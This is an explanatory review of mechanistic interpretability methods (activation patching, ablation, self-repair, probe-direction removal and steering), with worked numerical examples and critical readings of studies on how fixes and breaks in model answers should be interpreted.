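In this example, patching and ablation change the score by the same amount, because each component adds 2 in one run and nothing in the other. Real components usually contribute something in both runs. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a simplified model whose components add to the score independently. If a component contributes u in the run that supplies the patch and v in the run that receives it, then

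change from patching = u − v,

change from ablating = −v.

The effect of patching a component doesn't limit the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. If a head adds 2 to the score for "Rome" regardless of the landmark, patching it has no effect, but ablating it lowers the score by 2.

Khemais proves that every single-component patch can flip a decision even when no single-component ablation does. For example, suppose three components each contribute −0.5 in the receiving run and +1 in the other run, and the rest of the model adds 0.5 in both. The receiving run's score is −1. Patching any one component raises it to +0.5, which flips the decision, while ablating any one raises it only to −0.5.

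A component can be sufficient when patched and unnecessary when ablated even if it has no backup, although Khemais attributes this pattern to redundancy. Suppose there is only one component, with the same contributions as before (−0.5 normally, +1 when patched and 0 when ablated), and the rest of the model adds −0.5. The score is again −1, patching still raises it to +0.5, and ablating still raises it to −0.5. Only the patch flips the decision, because it changes the score by 1.5 and ablation changes it by 0.5.

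Ming Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports a similar disagreement in a language model. When Pythia-1B is given eight examples all labelled "cat", it also answers "cat" for a description of a dog. Copying the outputs of four heads from a run with balanced labels restored 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog", while copying the best single head restored 16.7%. Zeroing heads that seemed to promote the wrong label didn't help, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

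This suggests that a few heads are sufficient and none is necessary, but the two tests weren't equivalent. The heads for zeroing were chosen with a different method, and only one of that method's top two heads was among the four patched ones. Patching also added information from the balanced examples, whereas zeroing could only remove the push towards "cat".

### Self-repair

The three components in the example don't affect each other. In a transformer, later components read the residual stream, so removing an earlier one changes their input and often their output. Researchers use the term self-repair for cases where those changes offset part of the removal's effect.

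*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect in the name-completion task discussed earlier. GPT-2 small picks the right name mainly because three "name mover" heads copy it to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference between the names by only 5%, because other heads took over some of the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". They suspected that these resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages it not to rely on any one part.

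Dropout may contribute to self-repair in GPT-2, but it isn't required. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they ablated attention in the middle layers, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

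Some of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, which is called the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's favoured answer, but lowered it less after the ablation. The MLPs' share of the repair was larger when the ablated layer was deeper in the model.

The MLP response can look like a backup even though nothing replaces the removed head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit, and a later MLP responds by subtracting 7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3. Because the head directly added 10, 70% of the expected loss seems to have been repaired.

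Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads and found that repair was partial and varied widely between prompts. They traced some of the repair to neurons that work like the MLP in this example, and some to normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a component often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components count for more. If a head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 4, and removing it scales up the rest by 10%, the difference becomes 3.3 instead of 3.

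Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured these contributions separately in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). When they removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to retrieve the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of that, heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less, and normalisation accounted for most of the remainder.

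They then removed similar amounts of direct support in six Pythia models of different sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Direct support removed (logits) | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | +0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | +0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | −0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | −0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | −0.58 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that supported the right name slightly increased its average lead. These models may have had more suppression for the removal to undo. In the smallest, suppressing heads took away about 1.1 logits before any ablation, compared with 0.2 in the largest. Backup heads still made up for part of the removal in the largest model, since holding them at their original outputs increased the drop in the right name's lead from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

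These averages don't show how many prompts moved each way. The models got almost every name right, with average leads of about 4 to 5 logits, so shifts this small would probably change few answers. The results also don't establish that large models repair themselves less in general, since McGrath and colleagues found strong repair in a 7-billion-parameter model on a different task.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the models' ability to tell true from false. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on a statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, instead of deleting them. At each step,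 they measured how strongly later components supported the right verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components, of which 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change. As the original signal weakened, 52 of those shifted towards supporting the right verdict and 16 shifted away from it. Straight lines fitted to three steps also predicted the results at other steps fairly well. The researchers found no sign of a backup that stays off until the signal disappears. They conclude that self-repair happens when existing opposition weakens.

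That is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task, but weaker evidence that all self-repair has a single explanation. They chose components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsehood, and the straight-line pattern broke down when they pushed the signal beyond its opposite value. In GPT-2's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

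### Finding backups by ablating jointly

A backup can look useless in an ordinary ablation test because the component it backs up is still doing the work. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if the experimenter tests components only one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore begins by removing a known set of primary components. It then gives every other component the score

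effect of ablating it without the primary set − effect of ablating it with the primary set present.

The effect is the size of the change in the model's logits, weighted by each token's original probability. If ablating a head has an effect of 0.1 at first and 0.8 after the primary components are removed, its score is 0.7. A head whose ablation has the same effect in both conditions scores 0, even if that effect is large.

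Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The backups therefore responded to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

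To check whether the top-ranked heads caused the repair, Gong and colleagues held them at their original outputs. Removing the name movers alone lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the eight top-ranked heads fixed as well lowered it by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. The known backups were already somewhat active before the removal, contributing 0.57 logits together, and they contributed 1.68 after it. Their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed, which fits the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

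The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, the rank correlation between the score and the amount of repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads filled in missing parts of a circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five of the eight. The experimenter must also know the primary components in advance to use the method.

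It also would not detect the redundancy in the three-component example, where each component always changes the score by 2. To find that redundancy, the experimenter has to remove components together and count the answers that change. With a threshold of 1, even removing two components doesn't change the answer, so only removing all three shows that the answer depends on them. If the experimenter doesn't know which components to group, the number of combinations to test grows quickly, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

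Another approach is to remove two components and put one back. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, did this in a model with four parallel residual streams instead of one. When they removed streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the change in the output, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. For streams 1 and 3, the figures were 67% and 82%. Streams 0 and 2 are therefore closer to being interchangeable, while stream 3 compensates for the loss of stream 1 better than the reverse. The percentages measure how closely the output probabilities return to their original values, so they don't show whether the ablations fixed or broke any answers.

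### Components that oppose the answer

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that do the reverse of the name movers. These negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

A head like this may oppose whichever answer the model currently favours, whether or not that answer is right. Removing the head can then fix some answers and break others, as in these invented cases, where positive numbers count towards the right answer.

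| Logit difference before the head acts | Head adds | Final difference | Final difference without the head | Outcome of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 | Fix |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | Break |
| +4 | −2 | +2 | +4 | Kept right |

If the three cases were equally common, removing the head would change two answers out of three but leave accuracy the same. It would also raise the average logit difference from +0.67 to +1.33, which would make the head look purely harmful. GPT-2 small's name-completion task has little room for such fixes, because the model already prefers the right name 99.3% of the time.

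Ablation studies rarely count fixes and breaks prompt by prompt. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) comes close by reporting separate totals for the two classes in a yes-or-no classification task. After the removal of six heads that mattered most for recognising positive cases, the model correctly classified 257 fewer positives and 50 more negatives. The removal therefore broke at least 257 answers and fixed at least 50.

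The study suggests that the removed heads sometimes reinforced the wrong class. But removing six heads that one criterion had identified as important for *negative* cases had almost the same effect: the model classified 273 fewer positives and 47 more negatives correctly. Both ablations may simply have made the model more likely to answer "negative".

Removing a head can also produce a net gain. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Removing one harmful head from its image encoder improved average recall, the share of correct matches found, by up to 1.2%. That figure is the best of many single-head tests, so luck probably inflated it. Removing all the apparently harmful heads together improved the results further on several test subsets, so luck is less likely to explain the whole gain. We can't tell from these averages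 how many correct matches the model lost.

### Does removing one direction remove the information?

The same information can be present along several directions in a model. Researchers often ablate the direction that a linear probe has found and check whether the model can still do its task. If accuracy hardly changes, they may wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the information.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Ablating the direction it reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but the activation still contains y, and a new probe can read it from the second number. The ablation breaks answers if later layers read the first number, but breaks none if they read the second.

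Jiang tested this on small models trained to track a changing state, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After removing the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the altered activations. In one model, the original probe was 98.7% accurate and the new one 98.8%. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets were nested, the ablation reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. So the information may still be present after an ablation that causes many breaks, and the model may still need it even if the ablation causes none.

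A stricter test removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe, removes that direction too, and repeats until new probes do no better than chance. On the odd-or-even task and an object-reordering task, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found this way eliminated 78% to 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most about 4%.

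Even this test has limits, because it often removed most of an activation's 128 dimensions. Jiang stopped after 100 removals, and in many cases a new probe could still read some of the information. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions also did a lot of damage. In one run on the odd-or-even task, the probe's accuracy fell to chance after 23 removals, but the model lost no accuracy. That model evidently didn't need the information in a form a linear probe could read at that layer, though it may have stored the information in a more complicated form.

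The same caution applies to the medical exam study that erased a single "overthinking" direction. The breaks show that erasing it disturbed the model, but other directions may still have carried the information.

### Can the ablation method cause the breaks?

Ablation always replaces the original activation with something else, and the replacement can affect the answer. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one, and that higher values push the model towards "true". The next table shows what different ablations do to the neuron on the true statement.

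| Replacement | New activation | Effect on the true statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Pushes strongly towards "false" |
| Mean over both kinds of statement | 4 | Removes the difference between true and false |
| Sample from another true statement | 5 | Changes nothing |
| Sample from a false statement | 3 | Reverses the signal |

Zeroing the neuron changes its value 2.5 times as much as swapping in its value for the false statement. When the statement is already false, zeroing pushes the neuron further towards "false". The ablation could therefore break answers on true statements and fix mistakes on false ones, even though the experimenter only meant to remove the neuron's information.

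Mean ablation avoids this problem here, but not on every prompt. If another pair of statements gives activations of 4.6 and 4.4, replacing 4.6 with the overall mean of 4 moves the neuron three times as far as a swap would. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that the same ablation method intervenes much more strongly on some prompts than on others, and the experimenter doesn't control by how much. Some of the resulting values lie outside the range that the matched statements produce.

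An average can also be a value that never occurs. If a head's output along some direction is always +3 or −3, its mean may be 0, which later layers have never received from that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* therefore describes mean ablation as reducing the risk of unusual activations rather than eliminating it.

The choice of texts for the average matters too. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name belonged in a certain place but removed information about which name was repeated. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output, so they avoided it.

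Resample ablation uses values that the component actually produces, but they can conflict with the rest of the current run. On the Colosseum prompt, a head's output from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower may push the model towards "Paris". If the answer breaks, the cause could be the lost support for "Rome" or the added support for "Paris". The result also depends on which prompt is sampled. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation because single replacements varied so much. An experimenter can count how many of the replacements break each answer. A break with all 15 is much stronger evidence that the component supported the answer than a break with only one.

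A coding mistake can have similar effects. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that one way to zero a single head, which seems natural, acts after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it removes a bit of each. On a copying task, the effects measured this way correlated at only 0.06 with those from correct ablations, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

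## What does an imbalance between fixes and breaks say about the mechanism?

The number of answers an intervention fixes or breaks depends both on what it changes inside the model and on how close each answer was to changing. Agarwal and colleagues partly separated these two factors in their study of plus and minus signs by sorting the cases according to which sign the model had written and whether it was right.

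### One wrong sign

They gave five models two kinds of problem, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. Both require long calculations in which one wrong sign can make the answer wrong. In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus before −4 × 30, so it added 120 instead of subtracting it. The rest of its arithmetic was right, but it answered 323 instead of 83.

The team collected 1,528 solutions with a mistake of this kind and 1,725 correct ones, and sorted them into four cohorts: wrong minuses, wrong pluses, right minuses and right pluses. They replayed each solution up to the sign and compared the model's logits for minus and plus at that point, with and without steering. A repair is therefore a change to one sign, which doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. At high steering strengths, the full solutions often ended without a readable answer.

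They used 1,000 of the cases to choose the layers and kept the other 2,253 for testing. Before scoring the test cases, they committed to six predictions for each model and set numerical pass marks for most of them. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 held.

To find a direction for steering, they took the output weights that turn the model's final vector into a logit for each token. They subtracted the weights for plus from the weights for minus, adjusted the result for normalisation, and scaled it to length 1. If d is this direction and m is the output of an MLP, the steered output is

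m − α(m · d)d.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this at two late layers. Suppose a layer writes +2 along d, which favours minus. Setting α to 1 removes the 2, and setting it to 3 turns it into −4, which favours plus. If the layer writes −2, setting α to 3 turns it into +4, which favours minus. They describe the method as removing minus, but at high strength it reverses whatever the two layers write along d.

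### Does the direction carry "minus" or "wrong"?

The next table gives the results for determinants at α = 3. A case counts as flipped or broken if the sign that had the lower logit now has the higher one.

| Model | Wrong minuses flipped | Wrong pluses flipped | Right minuses broken | Right pluses broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
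| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

In Llama, 33 of the 42 flips among wrong minuses were fixes. The other nine turned a correct sign into a wrong one, which can happen because the replayed model doesn't always favour the sign it originally wrote.

The Llama results indicate that the direction carries "minus" rather than "this sign is wrong". Subtracting it broke 95% of the correct minuses but none of the correct pluses. General disturbance can't explain this difference, because a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minuses across all the models and tasks, and broke no correct answers.

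This finding is less surprising given that the direction comes from the output weights for two tokens, which contain no information about whether a sign is correct in a particular calculation. The experiment shows that the late layers influence the sign along this direction, but another direction might still distinguish mistaken minuses from correct ones. Agarwal and colleagues leave that question open.

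"Minus" is also too simple a description, since the intervention corrected 29 pluses that Llama had wrongly written. It could do this because Llama's last layers tend to push towards whichever sign the model is about to write, so reversing their output favours minus when the model is about to write a plus. The reversal should therefore have broken some correct pluses too, but those may have had larger margins. The written sign led by a median of 26.0 logits in Llama's correct determinants and 7.1 in its wrong ones, but these medians combine pluses and minuses, so they don't show whether the margins differed for pluses alone.

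Llama's right minuses broke far more often than its wrong minuses flipped, but the intervention also pushed harder on the right ones. It multiplies what the layers write, so its effect is larger where they write more. At α = 1, it lowered the lead of the right minuses by 5.65 logits on average, while even at α = 3 it lowered the lead of the wrong minuses by only 4.52. The imbalance therefore doesn't show that right answers are more fragile.

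### Do amplifying layers resist steering?

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish "stamp" layers, which push towards a minus sign regardless of which sign the model is writing, from "amplifier" layers, which strengthen the sign it is already writing. To tell them apart, they calculated how much each layer's output directly adds to the written sign's lead over the other sign. When Qwen wrote a plus in a determinant, its layer 75 reduced the plus's lead by 0.72 logits in wrong answers and 1.02 in right ones. Llama's layer 79 increased the lead by 2.99 logits in wrong answers and 3.38 in right ones.

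A mechanism that favors a minus sign regardless of the correct answer would help explain why wrong minuses outnumber wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491 across the models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn to favor the minus sign from written mathematics, where negative numbers carry a sign and positive ones usually don't.

The distinction correctly predicts part of the table. Reversing a stamp should never harm a plus, and in Qwen it flipped none of the 133 pluses. It also raised the lead of the wrong pluses by 2.44 logits. The breaks are evidence about the mechanism here, because their pattern depends on the direction in which the layers were already pushing.

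The authors also conclude that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers, but their own results contradict this. They call Llama a pure amplifier, yet on integration by parts the subtraction flipped 21 of its 26 wrong minuses, all of them repairs, which was the highest rate for any model on either task. In Qwen, which they call the purest stamp, it flipped 13 of 35 on the same task and 11 of 39 on determinants. These results suggest the opposite, but with only five models it would be hard to establish any rule about which kind of layer resists steering.

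### Copying activations between right and wrong answers

In a separate experiment, Agarwal and colleagues replaced a late layer's activation just before the sign with an average from other runs. Averages from correct runs fixed almost none of the mistakes. The researchers explain this by saying that right and wrong answers have much the same activations at the stamp layers, so these averages had nothing specific to mistakes to replace.

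The average may also contribute to the imbalance. Depending on the model, between 66% and 88% of the correct signs in determinants were minuses. An average over them would mostly favour minus, so it could hardly turn a wrong minus into a plus. An average over only the correct pluses would be a fairer test.

In the opposite direction, the authors report that activations from errors broke correct answers, such as 79 of 107 in Mistral. That number appears to come from the subtraction experiment. The preregistered results list it at α = 3, a setting that copying doesn't have, and subtraction broke exactly 79 of Mistral's right signs in the determinant test cases (53 minuses and 26 pluses). The figure is therefore poor evidence that copying from errors breaks correct answers. The Llama results do describe copying. Activations from errors lowered the right sign's lead by 1.5 logits at one layer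 and 3.1 at another, but broke none of 130 answers.

### Why did Phi-4 resist?

Subtracting the direction had a large effect on Phi-4, although it changed few signs. On determinants, it reduced the margin favoring the wrong minus signs by 8.8 logits on average, almost twice as much as in Llama. But the median margin in Phi's errors was 17.8 logits, so only 6 of 173 errors flipped. On integration by parts, the average shift was 14.9 logits, and 4 of 108 errors flipped.

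When Agarwal and colleagues raised the steering strength α to 12 at a single layer, the lead fell by 15.0 logits on average and 12 of 57 mistakes flipped. Choosing the strength separately for each case flipped about half. So Phi's large margins explain much, but perhaps not all, of its resistance at ordinary strengths.

Another explanation given in the paper is the number of layers involved. In most of the models, a few late layers contributed most to the sign, while in Phi the contributions were spread fairly evenly over about fifteen, so steering two of them leaves the other contributions in place. The paper's main comparison treats Phi as the best-localised model because the lead of the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of its determinant errors. The spread across layers weakens that comparison, because the depth of a peak doesn't measure how many layers produce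 it.

Removing the sign direction from the five layers chosen for Phi lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.19 logits on determinants, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70 on average. On integration by parts, ablating the fifteen layers with the largest contributions raised the wrong sign's lead by 2.23. Either other layers compensated, or a layer's direct contribution is a poor guide to how much Phi's answer depends on that layer.

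Small effects from single layers and a large effect from several together can come from redundancy or from layers that simply add their contributions, like the three components in the earlier example. Agarwal and colleagues regard this pattern as the signature of redundancy in the other models. But in Llama's determinants, ablating the two strongest layers separately lowered the lead by 1.79 and 1.39 logits, a total of 3.18. Ablating five layers together lowered it by 4.25, so there is no sign that one layer made up for the loss of another.

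Self-repair would make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. The Qwen results are slight evidence of this. The strongest layer's effect was 0.46 and the other four were at most 0.42 each, so all five add up to at most 2.14, but the joint effect was 2.52.

### One patch with opposite effects

The same patch can also push successes and failures in opposite directions. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" in a question about the capital of France. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used the forbidden word on 624 of 2,500 prompts. Rana took 125 successes and 125 failures, and copied activations at the answer position from a run without the instruction into the run with it. (The figures here come from a corrected version, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding a fault in the original patching code,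 among other errors.)

| Layers patched | Change in the forbidden word's probability, successes | Change, failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way |
| 20–25 | Rose by 0.01 to 0.07 | Fell by 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 26–27 | Rose by 0.24 to 0.38 | Fell by 0.11 to 0.14 |

Undoing the instruction's effect made the forbidden word more likely where the model had obeyed and less likely where it had disobeyed. Rana considers the second result consistent with priming, where naming the word makes the model more likely to say it. But he attributes most failures to the last layers not suppressing the word enough, and only a minority to priming.

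The largest effect, at layer 27, is guaranteed by the method. Layer 27 is the last layer, so copying its activation reproduces the output the model gives without the instruction. The change of +0.38 is the amount by which the instruction had lowered the word's probability in the successes, which Rana could have calculated without patching. The results for layers 20 to 25 are more informative because later layers still had to process the copied activation.

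Part of the gap between the two groups also comes from how they are defined, as Rana acknowledges. A failure is a prompt on which the model says the word despite the instruction, so the word's probability with the instruction is bound to be high.

The average for failures also combines opposite effects. In failures where the model was unlikely to say the word without the instruction (a probability below 0.2), the instruction raised the probability by 0.41 on average. In failures where the probability was already at least 0.8, the instruction lowered it by 0.19, which wasn't enough. Rana chose the patching sample to cover five probability ranges equally, so it contains a larger share of low-probability prompts than the full set of failures does. In the full set, the instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures. Copying the final activation would lower it in most of the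 others.

The patch moves each answer back to where it was before the instruction, which may be in either direction. It can therefore have opposite effects on successes and failures even if the component's function doesn't change.

### Do causally important layers resist repair?

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer where patching corrects many mistakes is also a good place for a permanent repair. They took questions that a model answered correctly in clean form but wrongly when the text contained typos, wrongly scanned letters or similar errors. At each layer, they copied in the activation from the clean question and counted how many answers this corrected. They then trained adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, on groups of up to five neighbouring layers and measured the change in accuracy on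 maths problems containing such errors.

In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8. Adapters on layers 0–4 and 5–9 lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 0.9 points. In Llama-3-8B, where patching also worked best in the early layers, the losses were 2.5 and 6.4 points. The deepest adapters raised accuracy by 0.2 points in Phi-3.5 and 1.1 points in Llama-3-8B. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers patching identifies are the worst places for an adapter. Their results support this for layers 5–9 of Llama-3-8B, but in Phi-3.5 the worst adapter was on the next group of layers up, where it lowered accuracy by 5.3 points.

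The two tests also measure different things. The patching test covered only failures, so it could produce fixes but no breaks. The adapters acted on every question, so their score is the net of fixes and breaks. Patching also supplies the exact activation from the clean question, while an adapter has to learn one change that suits all questions.

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses to disruption of later layers. Adapters changed the activations for clean questions in every layer after the adapter, and the earliest adapters caused the largest total change. Adapters on all layers lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8.1 to 14.1 points, so they must have turned at least that share of all answers from right to wrong. The researchers would have to report fixes and breaks separately to show whether early adapters also fail to fix wrong answers.

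The patching results also need a control, because they include only fixes among failures. In Qwen2.5-14B, copying clean activations into the first third of the layers corrected 73.1% of the failures, but a random patch corrected 20.5%.

### What could each pattern mean?

Each pattern of fixes and breaks has several possible explanations. The table lists the main ones, with experiments that could tell them apart.

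| Pattern | Possible mechanisms | Experiment that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| **Many fixes, few breaks** | The direction carries the mistake itself; it carries ordinary content, but right answers have larger margins; it uses a pathway that is normally inactive | Compare right and wrong answers with equal margins; check whether the fixes survive when later activations stay within their normal range |
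| **Few fixes, many breaks** | Right answers need this component, but the mistakes arise elsewhere; right answers share the content that the direction carries; the intervention damages the model generally | Divide right answers by content; try random and unrelated directions of the same size |
| **Many of both** | The component favours one answer whatever the question; it opposes whichever answer is ahead; answers vary by chance | Divide cases by the answer the model favoured beforehand; rerun the unmodified model |
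| **Few of either** | Other components can do the same job; margins are large; the site is wrong; the code didn't apply the intervention | Measure logit differences; ablate components together; increase the strength; run an intervention known to work |

Dividing the cases by content made the biggest difference in the sign study. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only the mistakes in Llama's determinants, they would have counted 62 repairs among 189 cases and perhaps recommended the method. All 72 correct plus signs stayed correct, which is evidence against the idea that correct reasoning in general depends on these layers. Without those cases, the 131 breaks among the correct minus signs might have suggested that it does. Liu's medical exam study didn't divide its cases this way, which is one reason it couldn't establish whether the "overthinking" direction was itself necessary for right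 answers or only overlapped with something that was.

Unequal margins can make an intervention look selective when it isn't. Suppose it cuts the lead of the model's top answer by 3 logits on every question. If the model's wrong answers lead the correct ones by 2 logits, and its right answers lead the alternatives by 10, the intervention fixes every mistake and breaks nothing, even though it does the same thing whether the model is right or wrong.

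Something like this seems to have happened in Qwen on integration by parts. Subtracting the minus direction corrected 13 of 35 wrong minuses and broke none of 50 right ones. The intervention pushed right and wrong answers the same way, but the right ones had a large enough lead to stay ahead. At α = 1, that lead had already fallen by 2.59 logits on average. The counts alone therefore don't show that the direction encodes whether a minus is wrong.

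### Right answers by the wrong pathway

An intervention that fixes many answers and breaks none may still not show how the model normally works. It can create activations that no ordinary prompt produces, and later layers may respond to them in ways that aren't part of the model's usual behaviour. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

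Each pathway consists of units that stay inactive on all the test prompts. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its input activations and produces an output only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest sum on any test prompt. If the highest sum is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.5, the unit outputs nothing on ordinary prompts. An intervention that raises the sum to 6.0 makes the unit output the excess, 1.5, which can change the answer. Switching the units off then shows whether the intervention depended on them.

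One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention succeeded if it made the model give the pronoun that suits another prompt, such as one about a queen. One of the interventions, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction to make such swaps succeed. Some models contained hidden pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range and that the models themselves never used. In those models, the trained direction worked mostly through these pathways in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes.

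On a task about matching verbs to subjects, the share of successes that relied on the hidden pathways was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen also tried penalising directions that produced unusual activations in later layers. With this penalty, the share on the pronoun task fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

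On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an altered activation lies from ordinary ones did worse than chance at detecting interventions that worked through a hidden pathway, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. These interventions tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones than genuine interventions did, possibly because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron's activation to its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This measure identified wrong-pathway successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

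They then applied the same test to unmodified models. For patching, steering with average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of the successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the test misses nearly all cases in which neurons stay within their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons and at most 2.6% of the others.

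DAS gave more cause for concern when Liu and Chen prevented it from using either the direction that normally carries the answer or the main direction in which activations vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task then depended on out-of-range neurons. They can't confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right one in an unmodified model. A fix through an unusual pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants the correct answer, but it is poor evidence about why the model was wrong.

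### When nothing changes

An intervention that neither fixes nor breaks anything is especially hard to interpret. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, each once with a correct one-word answer attached and once with an incorrect one. Marín then copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the logit of the correct answer recovered.

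In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was about zero throughout. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on one kind of question, with a standard deviation of 0.96, and no group of layers stood out. Marín concludes that the mechanism might be spread over many layers, or might be in one place that the method failed to detect, and that the data can't show which.

The result may be even less informative than that. The two runs differ only in the last token, and earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so the activations at earlier positions are identical. Copying the last position's residual stream from the correct run should therefore reproduce the rest of that run exactly, giving a recovery of 1 at every layer. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, taking its recovery of about 1 at every layer, including the first, as a sign of faulty code. A recovery of 1 is the expected result, although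 the model's score of 1.38 on some questions does suggest a fault. If the experiment worked as described, the scores near zero are harder to explain than the scores near 1.

Marín proposes patching several consecutive layers together. In this design, that would have the same problem, because the residual stream at any one layer already carries the whole difference between the two runs. A better test would copy only what a single attention block or MLP adds to the residual stream. The mechanism is local if one of them restores most of the logit difference, and distributed if many of them each restore a little and their effects add up.
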